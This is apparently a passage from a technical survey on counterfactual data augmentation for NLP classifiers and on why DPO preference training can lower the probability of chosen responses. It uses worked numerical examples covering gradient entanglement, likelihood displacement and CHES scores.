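Models did well on the type of edit they were trained on but often did worse than the comparison model on other types. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence, but the 14-point loss on negation after training on insertions is hard to attribute to that variation. Training on phrase replacement, a broad category, transferred better to other types of edit.

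The harm depends on how much of the training data consists of narrow edits. When only 10% of Joshi and He's 7,000 training items were edits, models trained on one type of edit were no longer consistently worse than the comparison model on other types. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they replaced 683 of the 9,427 training items with single-word edits. Accuracy on quantifier edits rose from 61.0% to 70.8%, so even narrow edits can improve accuracy on other types of edit.

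With the number of examples held at 1,400, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training data included more types of edit. Collecting more edits from the same workers was less useful, presumably because they kept making the same kinds of change. Edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. The choice of model also mattered. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without it, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without it. A model with more pretraining may already learn from ordinary examples what the edits would have taught it.

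This may be why edits helped with film reviews and not with inference. Words such as "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same in product reviews as in film reviews, so a modest set of edits can cover much of the evidence for a review's sentiment. One sentence can contradict another in many more ways, so a similar set of edits probably covers less of the evidence for inference.

### Editors' habits and guesses

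Edits can also strengthen the shortcuts they are supposed to remove. In SNLI, a hypothesis with "no" or "not" is usually a contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise hypotheses to turn entailments into contradictions, and "no" was among the ten words the workers inserted most often. Joshi and He found that including the edits raised the share of negated hypotheses that were contradictions. On MNLI items that have a negated hypothesis but are not contradictions, training on the edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary data. Treating negation as a sign of contradiction probably also explains Huang and colleagues' result with "and false is not true".

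Editing in both directions doesn't solve this problem, because adding "no" to an entailment and deleting it from a contradiction both strengthen the word's association with contradiction. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that banning negation might not help either, since editors might find another shortcut.

Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, describe a bias that comes from how editors read the original. In their example, a classifier should judge whether a product review is helpful and ignore whether the reviewer liked the product, so editors change the sentiment and keep the label. Nine in ten reviewers write in a positive tone if they liked the product and a negative tone if they didn't. The rest are sarcastic and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about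 products they like.

An editor who sees a review with a positive tone will assume that the reviewer liked the product, which is right 90% of the time, and write a negative version. A sarcastic reviewer would have written a neutral version after a better experience, but that version never gets into the data. The classifier learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but it can treat a neutral tone in any way. Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based on the most likely reading never impose a stronger requirement on the model than edits based on all possible readings, and sometimes impose a weaker one. They did not test how often this matters. They propose giving editors several possible contexts for each text.

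### Looser edits and edits by language models

One response to the shortage of variety is to allow larger changes. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used versions of GPT-2 tuned to positive or negative text to write new sentences that reversed the original's sentiment but kept its main concepts, such as "film" and "source material". With training sets of equal size, RoBERTa's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 90.4% without edits, 91.0% with automatic antonym swaps, and 91.9% with either the looser rewrites or human edits. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Rewrites that ignored the original's content did worse, so Howard and colleagues conclude that the best rewrites fall somewhere between a minimal edit and an unrelated text. But in a sample they checked, only about half of the rewrites that stayed closer to the original had changed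 the sentiment. Part of the benefit may therefore come from more varied text rather than from the contrast in sentiment.

Newer language models can write and revise such edits. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had models refine their edits over several rounds of feedback, and report that training on the results substantially improved classifiers' performance and robustness. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested edits by language models in several languages. On a topic-classification dataset, training with them generally made classifiers more robust to human-edited examples. Kaushik and colleagues had already found gains on edited test items in 2019, and such gains don't answer Huang and colleagues' objection, which was about ordinary items from new sources.

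In *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *iFlip*, an edit is successful if it changes a model's prediction, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' workers had to change the correct answer. An edit may change the prediction only because the model makes a mistake on the new text. Using that prediction as the training label would teach the mistake.

### From labels to preferences

A classifier gives each text a label of its own, and a preference loss only compares two texts. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, argue that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, itself pushes models toward the edited features. Suppose a text's score is $e + u$, where $e$ comes from the edited words and $u$ from the unedited ones, and the model gives the positive label a probability of $\sigma(e+u)$. The original is positive with $e = 1$, and its edited version is negative with $e = -1$. The cross-entropy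 loss for the two texts is

$$-\log\sigma(1+u) - \log\sigma(1-u)$$

This is 0.82 at $u = 1$ and reaches its minimum of 0.63 at $u = 0$, so training drives the contribution of the unedited words toward zero. Qiu and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which also compares each text with many unrelated texts that have a different label. Telling those apart requires more than the edited words. Their method did better than every alternative they tried on three of four outside datasets for both reviews and inference, though some gains were slight.

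For a preference pair with the same scores, the Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma\big((1+u)-(-1+u)\big) = -\log\sigma(2)$. The unedited part's contribution, $u$, cancels out, so the loss is 0.13 whatever the value of $u$. The active suppression of unedited features, and the benefit that came with it, therefore depend on the classification loss. Edited reviews removed the classifier's reliance on "horror", but if a reward model already scores long answers higher, pairs of equal length don't directly correct this. In a neural network the cancellation is only approximate, because edited and unedited words share parameters.

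The limits on what the data covers should carry over to preference pairs, since they don't depend on the loss. A thousand pairs like the Danube one, each with a wrong sea in the rejected response, contain no direct evidence about wrong dates or faulty reasoning. Editors' habits should also carry over, and they may do more damage in preference data. Kaushik and colleagues' workers turned positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, so signs of editing didn't reveal the sentiment. If someone makes preference pairs only by damaging good answers, every rejected response is edited, and a model can lower its loss by learning to recognize clumsy edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes making pairs both by improving rejected answers and by degrading chosen ones, but warns that the rewriting may still change irrelevant features.

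## Sentiment labels that differ by one word

Preference pairs made from a template contain no traces of editing, because a script fills the same sentence with either the right or the wrong label. Yuan and colleagues made such pairs from tweets. In one version, the tweet "1 week to my Birthday!" has the chosen response "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected response "Negative sentiment based on my judgement".

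For a gloomy tweet, the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. As with Noji and Takamura's switched verbs, a model can't fit the whole dataset by always preferring one word, so it has to use the tweet to pick the label. But when Yuan and colleagues trained a model on these pairs with DPO, the chosen responses became less probable. To explain this, they first look at how a single training step affects each response.

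### One step of DPO

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_l$ the gradient of the rejected response's. One DPO step on a single pair adds $C(g_w - g_l)$ to the parameters. The step size $C$ equals $\eta\beta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows.

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step. (To get the inner product of two vectors, one multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results.) This gives

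$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $\|g\|^2$ is the squared length of a gradient. Each response's change depends on the other response's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. To this approximation, the gap between the two log-probabilities always grows, whatever happens to each of them.

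The chosen response gains probability if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response loses probability if it is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. The inner product can't exceed both squared lengths, so there are three cases:

| Inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with $g_w$ the shorter gradient | Falls | Falls further |
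| Between them, with $g_l$ the shorter gradient | Rises further | Rises |

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the log-probability gradients are $g_w = (1, 0)$ for the chosen response and $g_l = (2, 1)$ for the rejected one. Their inner product is 2 and their squared lengths are 1 and 5, so the chosen log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected one falls by $3C$. If the labels were swapped, the chosen log-probability would rise by $3C$ and the rejected one by $C$.

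Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which would explain why both log-probabilities often fall. One likely reason is that improbable tokens have larger gradients. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that for a token with probability $p$, the absolute values of the entries in the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's output scores add up to $2(1-p)$. That is 0.2 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.8 for one with probability 0.1. Since DPO usually makes rejected responses less probable, their gradients should tend to grow during training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar result for probabilities rather than log-probabilities, in which the initial probabilities determine the size of the change after one step and the similarity of the gradients determines its direction.

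The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can also fall together when the responses are not near-identical. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, but both values also fall in shorter runs.

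### A difference in the middle of a sentence

Near-identical responses tend to have similar gradients, which makes the inner product large. To find out which tokens are responsible, Yuan and colleagues analyzed a pair that differs at one token, with identical tokens before and after it. They replaced the network with a simpler model that has a freely adjustable score for each vocabulary token at each position. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into a vector of probabilities, $p$. The gradient of token $j$'s log-probability with respect to the scores at its position is then $e_j - p$, where $e_j$ has a 1 for token $j$ and 0 everywhere else.

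The gradient terms of the shared prefix cancel, so the step leaves the prefix unchanged in this simple model.

At the differing token, let "positive" have probability $p_+$ and "negative" $p_-$. The context is still the same, so the step is $C$ times $(e_+ - p) - (e_- - p) = e_+ - e_-$. It raises the score of "positive" and lowers the score of "negative" by the same amount. Taking inner products with the two tokens' gradients gives

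$$\Delta \log p_+ \approx C(1 - p_+ + p_-), \qquad \Delta \log p_- \approx -C(1 + p_+ - p_-)$$

If $p_+ = 0.5$ and $p_- = 0.3$, the log-probability of "positive" rises by 0.8 and that of "negative" falls by 1.2, again in multiples of $C$. Yuan and colleagues' main text has the opposite signs on $p_+$ and $p_-$ in the first formula, which would give a rise of 1.2 instead of 0.8. Their appendix has the signs used here, as does a separate derivation by Razin and colleagues. The right word gains under either formula, but the difference matters later in training. As the model becomes sure of the right word, the gain shrinks toward zero with the correct signs, whereas it would grow toward 2 with the opposite signs.

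A one-word response has no prefix or suffix, so in this model training always raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues prove that the probability of a chosen one-word response can't fall as long as the network's hidden representation of the prompt stays fixed.

In the shared suffix, the tokens are the same but the contexts differ. Let $p$ now be the probabilities after the chosen word and $q$ the probabilities after the rejected word. Yuan and colleagues treat the scores after the two words as the same parameters, so that changing one changes the other. The step is then $C$ times $(e_j - p) - (e_j - q) = q - p$, and

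$$\Delta \log p_j \approx C\,\langle e_j - p,\; q - p\rangle$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the suffix token has probability 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.6 after the rejected one. Then $e_j - p = (0.1, -0.1)$ and $q - p = (-0.3, 0.3)$, so the token's log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.06. DPO pushes the token up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, and the downward push is stronger because the token is less probable there. With shared parameters, the net push is downward. The token's log-probability falls by 0.24 in the rejected response, so the margin still grows.

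Thirteen such suffix tokens would subtract 0.78 from the 0.8 gained at the differing word, leaving the chosen response a small gain. Fourteen would subtract 0.84, making the chosen response as a whole less probable. Once the model has mostly learned the label, fewer tokens are enough to do this. If "positive" has probability 0.9 and "negative" 0.05, the gain at the differing word is only 0.15, and three such tokens outweigh it.

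By the same formulas, the chosen response in the Danube pair should gain probability at first, because "Black" would gain 0.7. "Sea.", with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.84, would lose only about 0.013 if the vocabulary had two tokens.

One of the two assumptions behind the drop in the suffix's probability, which Yuan and colleagues took from earlier work by Pal and colleagues, is that the suffix token is at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one, and that every other token is at most as likely. If the suffix token's probability is instead 0.6 after the chosen word and 0.9 after the rejected one, the token gains 0.24 in the chosen response and 0.06 in the rejected one. A chosen word that is unusual before the suffix could therefore make both suffixes more likely.

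The other assumption is that the scores in the two contexts are the same parameters. A real network computes them from a hidden representation of each context, and these representations only partly overlap. Suppose only the output layer is trainable and the two hidden vectors have length one. Ignoring the other positions, the change in the example becomes $C(0.02 - 0.08\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the hidden vectors (here, their inner product), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. With no overlap, the suffix token gains 0.02. It loses probability once $\rho$ exceeds 0.25, which seems likely for contexts as close as "Positive sentiment based" and "Negative sentiment based". Razin and colleagues' CHES score builds on overlaps of this kind, summed over whole responses.

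### Why the prefix still moves

The prefix terms cancel in a real network too, but the prefix's probabilities can still change because the step changes parameters that the network uses at every position.

Yuan and colleagues work this out for responses that differ only in their last token. Let $A$ be the sum of the prefix tokens' gradients, and $b_w$ and $b_l$ the gradients of the two last tokens. The prefix gradients cancel, leaving a step of $C(b_w - b_l)$, which changes the prefix's log-probability by $C\langle A, b_w - b_l\rangle$. Because this change is the same in both responses, it doesn't affect the margin, and the loss doesn't correct it.

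Suppose that "positive" gains 0.8, "negative" loses 1.2, and each of 20 prefix tokens loses 0.05. The chosen response then changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −2.2, so the gap grows by 2.0, as much as it would with a fixed prefix. Yuan and colleagues point out that a large total change across the prefix tokens is more likely when the prefix is longer. If that change is positive, the rejected response may rise along with the chosen one.

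Removing the prefix from the loss doesn't prevent this. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes training on reasoning paths that share a prefix, with a mask that excludes the prefix from the DPO loss. In standard DPO, such a mask changes neither the margin nor the gradient, because the prefix's terms already cancel. *TAB-PO* points out a related problem. When a model is unsure of part of the shared prefix, DPO gives it no direct push toward the right token.

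### Four formats for one label

To test the theory, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, first on example answers and then with DPO. They used tweets with a positive or negative label and put the label into four response formats:

| Format | Chosen response for a positive tweet | Chosen log-probability during DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | Fell |
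| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | Fell more |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | Used to compare token gradients |

The cosine similarity between the chosen and rejected gradients followed the same order. With the single-token format, it dropped quickly and then stayed negative. It was positive with the short suffix and higher with the long one.

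For one pair with both a prefix and a suffix, Yuan and colleagues drew a heat map comparing the gradients of individual tokens in the two responses. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a cosine similarity below zero, while identical tokens had much higher similarities, close to 1 in some cases. The inner product for the whole pair is the sum of the inner products between these token gradients, so one differing word among many identical ones does little to reduce it.

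Saini and colleagues found something similar in ordinary preference data. Very common tokens make up most of what two responses share. When they left these tokens out of the score, the average similarity between the chosen and rejected gradients fell at every point in training they checked.

The experiment supports the predicted order of the formats better than it supports the explanation. For both suffix formats, the inner product stayed below the threshold, so the chosen log-probability should have risen according to the single-step formula, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation may be too loose. The formula also describes a step on only one pair, whereas training combines many, and Razin and colleagues prove that other training examples can lower the probability of a chosen response.

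Response length may also explain some of the difference between the short and long formats. A longer suffix adds tokens that can lose probability for reasons other than gradient similarity at the label. Comparing equally long responses, with the label at the beginning of one and at the end of the other, would help separate the two effects.

Yuan and colleagues report that, before this experiment, Pal and colleagues had observed that chosen responses lose probability under DPO when the edit distance between the responses is small. The edit distance is one word in all four sentiment formats, so it can't by itself explain why the chosen response's probability rose in one format and fell in the others. Dividing it by the number of words gives 1 for the single token, 1/2 for the short suffix and 1/6 for the long one, which matches the observed order.

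Razin and colleagues tested length-normalized edit distance on two public preference datasets. They trained models on separate sets of 512 pairs, each with a different level of similarity, and edit distance did not predict which sets would lower the chosen log-probability. The average chosen log-probability rose at almost every similarity level. They accept Pal and colleagues' result for controlled settings but not as a general rule. Even the closest pairs in ordinary datasets may be much less alike than two sentences from one template, which would help explain why the findings differ.

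### The right word in a less likely sentence

A model can get better at choosing the label while the chosen response becomes less probable. Here is a made-up example for a positive tweet:

| Part of the response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "It has a" | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "positive" after those words | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The rest after "positive" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Whole chosen response | 0.32 | 0.27 |
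| "negative" after "It has a" | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The rest after "negative" | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Whole rejected response | 0.19 | 0.01 |

When the model begins with "It has a", it is now 18 times as likely to continue with "positive" as with "negative", up from less than twice as likely before. It has learned which label fits the tweet, at least in this sentence, but it has also become less likely to use the sentence.

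Whether that is a problem depends on what the model writes instead. If the lost probability has gone to responses such as "The mood is positive", the model still gives the right label, which is enough if only the label matters. If it has gone to "This tweet sounds negative", the model has learned only a token-level artifact. The lost probability may also have gone to text with no label. In tasks where only one exact wording is correct, any fall in its probability is harmful.

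The log-probability of the chosen response is the same in all of these cases, so only sampling or a rewording test could distinguish them. Yuan and colleagues tracked log-probabilities and gradients, so their results don't show how well GPT-2 labeled new tweets or whether it could label them using different wording.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, tracked where the probability goes by training a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability at first. Later in training, when the rejected responses had almost none left, the chosen ones lost probability and the two unseen ones gained it. Yan and colleagues argue that chosen responses lose probability along with rejected ones because the two often share tokens and patterns.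 That can't be the reason in their small network, where each response is a single category with no tokens.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a different outcome, in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely under the model. We can't determine from either result where the probability went in the sentiment experiment.

### Adding a likelihood term

An obvious remedy is to reward the model directly for keeping the chosen response likely. Several losses do this by adding $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the DPO loss, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The extra term adds $\eta\alpha\|g_w\|^2$ to the change in the chosen log-probability, which is never negative. But it also affects the rejected response. With $k = \alpha/(\beta c)$, the changes after one step are

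$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left((1+k)\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left((1+k)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

When the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses are similar, raising the probability of the chosen response also raises that of the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues note that this similarity makes it easier for the chosen response to gain probability and harder for the rejected one to lose it.

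The earlier example shows how much the weight matters. Take responses that begin with the differing word and continue with 14 suffix tokens, each with probability 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one. "Positive" has probability 0.5, "negative" 0.3, and a third word the remaining 0.2. At the first step with $\beta = 0.1$, the changes in multiples of $C$ are:

| | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.15$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
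|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | +0.80 | +1.94 | +8.40 |
| "Negative" | −1.20 | −2.46 | −9.60 |
| Each suffix token, chosen response | −0.06 | 0 | +0.34 |
| Each suffix token, rejected response | −0.24 | 0 | +1.36 |
| Whole chosen response | −0.04 | +1.94 | +13.16 |
| Whole rejected response | −4.56 | −2.46 | +9.44 |

A weight of 0.15 is just enough to stop the losses in the suffix. With a weight of 1, the wrong sentence as a whole becomes more probable, even though the wrong word becomes less probable. Training makes the suffix more likely after "positive" and, because the parameters are shared, after "negative" too. This is harmless if the label is what matters, because the model generates the label before the suffix. But it means a rise in the rejected response's probability is no better a guide to what the model has learned than a fall in the chosen response's probability.

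A weight that works at the beginning may be too strong later, because $c$ shrinks as the margin grows while $\alpha$ stays fixed. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Rethinking DPO* about the common setting $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. From the start, the likelihood term pushes the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its share increases as the margin grows. They warn that this can cause overfitting and move the model far from the reference model.

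Cho and colleagues also plotted the combined loss for a chosen response with reference probability 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss had the same weakness as plain DPO. With $\alpha = 1$ it favored the intended outcome, and with $\alpha = 10$ it favored extreme departures from the reference model. These plots assume that training can change each probability separately. It can't do that for near-identical responses, so the plots may not show the right $\alpha$ for them.

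On TL;DR, Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen response's log-probability rose consistently under four losses with terms that explicitly support it, while both responses' log-probabilities tended to fall under DPO. Pal and colleagues designed one of the four, DPOP, to prevent the fall they had observed. According to Yuan and colleagues, DPOP behaves like DPO as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, and adds a penalty when it is less probable. The summaries in TL;DR are not near-identical, however, so these runs don't show how the terms would affect the sentiment pairs.

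*TD-DPO* (2026) gives a reason for caution with small edits. The researchers trained a model for conversations on autism intervention to be less sycophantic, using pairs that share long passages and differ in a few places. They compared methods that reweight tokens in only the chosen response, only the rejected response, or both. Reweighting only the chosen response changed the probabilities of the shared tokens most, although these tokens were already well formed. Larger changes were associated with worse overall performance and signs of degeneration, such as longer or repetitive output. Reweighting only the rejected response changed these probabilities least and best balanced reducing sycophancy with keeping other abilities. These methods differ from adding a likelihood term, but they also change how strongly training pushes on the chosen response.

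Cho and colleagues' own method also limits the fall, but without adding a likelihood term. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. This mixture can't drop below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, which limits how much the model can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, or half when $\lambda = 0.5$.

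Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length before subtracting. The chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|(1 - \cos)$ and the rejected one in proportion to $-\|g_l\|(1 - \cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. To a first approximation, the chosen log-probability can't fall and the rejected one can't rise. But both changes shrink as the gradients become more alike, so the model would learn slowly from near-identical pairs with long shared suffixes.

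## Preferring "No" to "Never", and choosing between two refusals

In the sentiment experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the chosen response gained probability only in the one-word format. Razin and colleagues, who studied likelihood displacement, also trained models on one-word responses, but the chosen word lost probability at some point in every run. In some runs, a word with the opposite meaning to the chosen one gained probability.

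Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The answer is the same if "No" loses probability to "no", but if it loses probability to "Yes", the model has learned roughly the reverse of what the pair's writer wanted.

### One prompt and one pair

The prompts came from a dataset called Persona. Each contained a statement and the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" Razin and colleagues first trained the models for one pass on 1,000 such prompts with suitable one-word answers. Statements that the ends justify the means were randomly paired with "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", and statements against that view with "Yes", "Sure" or something similar. They then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt with a single preference pair. They did this ten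 times for each pair, using different prompts, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

The table shows results for three models with one, two and eight billion parameters. The last column gives the chosen word's average gain between the start of DPO and step 100, where it was among the three tokens that had gained most.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in chosen word | Gained with a different meaning | Chosen word at step 100 |
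|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | In top three in one of eight runs |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None | Not in top three |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | +0.86 |

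The falls look dramatic because each is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs. In four of the six rows, the chosen word's probability still ended well above where it started. OLMo-1B's "Yes", for example, first climbed to 0.96 and then lost most of that gain to versions of "yes" with a space in front, which are separate tokens. Llama-3-8B's "Yes" fell almost to zero for the same reason, and a user would hardly notice either change.

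The shifts to opposite meanings came early in training. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers after five steps in all eight stable runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, the biggest gainers were other spellings of "no", and this was still true at step 100. For Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top gainers in only one run of five, also at step five. The shifts were temporary, but this is only partly reassuring because developers often go through their preference data only once and may stop training at such a stage.

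Other researchers had attributed displacement to models that were too small, interference between training examples, longer responses, or the imitation phase before DPO. But displacement also occurred in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on one pair of single words, so none of the first three causes is necessary. Razin and colleagues also skipped the imitation phase and still saw falls of 0.10 to 0.99. With IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-probabilities, the falls ranged from 0.01 to 0.87.

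### How "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues call the model's hidden representation of the prompt the hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $W_z$, and its score before softmax is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$.

A DPO step on a one-word pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's. The score of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$. A token's score can therefore rise because its unembedding aligns with this difference, even if it doesn't resemble the chosen word's unembedding.

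Take a vocabulary of three words with these made-up unembeddings:

- No = (1, 1)
- Never = (0.5, 2)
- Yes = (1, −1)

"No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). Its inner product with "Yes" is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, with "No" it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and with "Never" it is 0.25 − 2 = −1.75. Moving the hidden embedding in this direction lowers the score of "No", lowers that of "Never" even more, and raises that of "Yes". If the hidden embedding starts at (2, 1), the probabilities change as follows:

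| Distance moved, in multiples of (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Never | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The probability of "No" rises at first, because "Never" is losing so much, and then falls. The two answers start out equally likely, and by the end "No" is 12 times as likely as "Never". The loss has improved and the pair would pass a ranking test, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

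In this example, the second number in each vector works like a scale from affirmation to negation. "Never" is further along it than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving toward affirmation. Subtracting one unembedding from another removes much of what the two words share, and the remainder may have little to do with the chosen word's meaning. To check this, Razin and colleagues split the difference for each of their six pairs into a part along the chosen word's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six. It was about 20 times as long for Gemma-2B's "No" over "Never", which had the smallest fall of the six, so this ratio doesn't predict how severe displacement will be.

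The calculation covers only the part of the update that moves the hidden embedding. A training step also changes the unembeddings, and that change always helps the chosen word.

### Why two results on single words disagree

With both parts included, a small step changes the chosen word's log-probability by a positive multiple of

$$(1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2 + \langle W_w - \bar W,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

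where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected words and $\bar W$ is the average of all unembeddings, weighted by probability. The first term comes from changing the unembeddings and can't be negative. The second comes from moving the hidden embedding and can have either sign.

Yuan and colleagues' theorem on single-token responses assumes a frozen hidden embedding and a trainable last layer. This removes the second term, so the chosen word always gains probability. They work out the case where the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including both responses, which makes the first term $\|h\|^2$. Razin and colleagues' proof for a fixed hidden embedding, mentioned earlier, agrees with this result, and they find displacement only when the embedding can change.

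This is also relevant to an earlier explanation of displacement, the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of a rejected response mostly raises the probability of responses that are already likely. Ren and Sutherland derived the effect in a model with a fixed hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues point out that in this setting the upward push on a one-word chosen response always compensates for the squeeze, so the effect can't fully explain displacement.

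Which term is larger depends on how far the hidden embedding moves. In the three-word example, $\|h\|^2$ is 5 and the second term stays below 1 in size over the first full move, so "No" would gain if both parts changed at the same rate. But a real hidden embedding depends on every layer of the network, and one step changes all of them, so it may move much further than a vector treated as a single set of parameters.

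Different assumptions explain why the theorems differ but not why the experiments do, since Yuan and colleagues presumably trained all of GPT-2 small and "Positive" still gained. The experimental results differ partly because Yuan and colleagues followed the overall trend during training, whereas Razin and colleagues reported the largest drop along the way. Measured from start to finish, most of Razin and colleagues' chosen words gained too. The choice of words could also matter. "Positive" and "Negative" are opposites, as are "Yes" and "No". In the runs in the first table, no words with a different meaning gained notably when "Yes" was preferred to "No", but some did for the pairs with similar meanings, "No" over "Never" and "Sure" over "Yes". There were exceptions with Gemma-2B, where preferring "Yes" to "No" also raised "Something" in the runs without the imitation phase and "Perhaps"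 in those with IPO.

The number of steps matters as well. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and unrelated responses hardly changed, though one similar in meaning to the chosen response also gained. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses lost probability. They attribute this to correlations in meaning between responses, which cause an update for one to affect others. One step on one pair may be too little to produce the later fall that Razin and colleagues observed.

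### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer responses, the model computes a hidden embedding before each token, from the prompt and the tokens so far. Let $S_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

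A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it should accompany more displacement. A response compared with itself scores zero.

Suppose hidden embeddings have two entries and the chosen response has two tokens. The model computes the first embedding from the prompt alone, so both responses share it. Let it be (1, 0), and let the chosen response's second embedding be (1, 1). Then $S_w = (2, 1)$ and $\|S_w\|^2 = 5$.

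| Rejected response | Its other embeddings | $S_l$ | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | (1, 0.8) | (2, 0.8) | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Dissimilar | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | −4.0 | −1.00 |
| Similar, one token longer | (1, 0.8), (1, 0.2) | (3, 1) | +2.0 | −0.08 |

The longer response scores highest because it adds another vector to the sum. In real models, nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on one dataset), so longer rejected responses tend to get higher scores. The length-normalized version uses averages instead of sums, which removes most of this effect.

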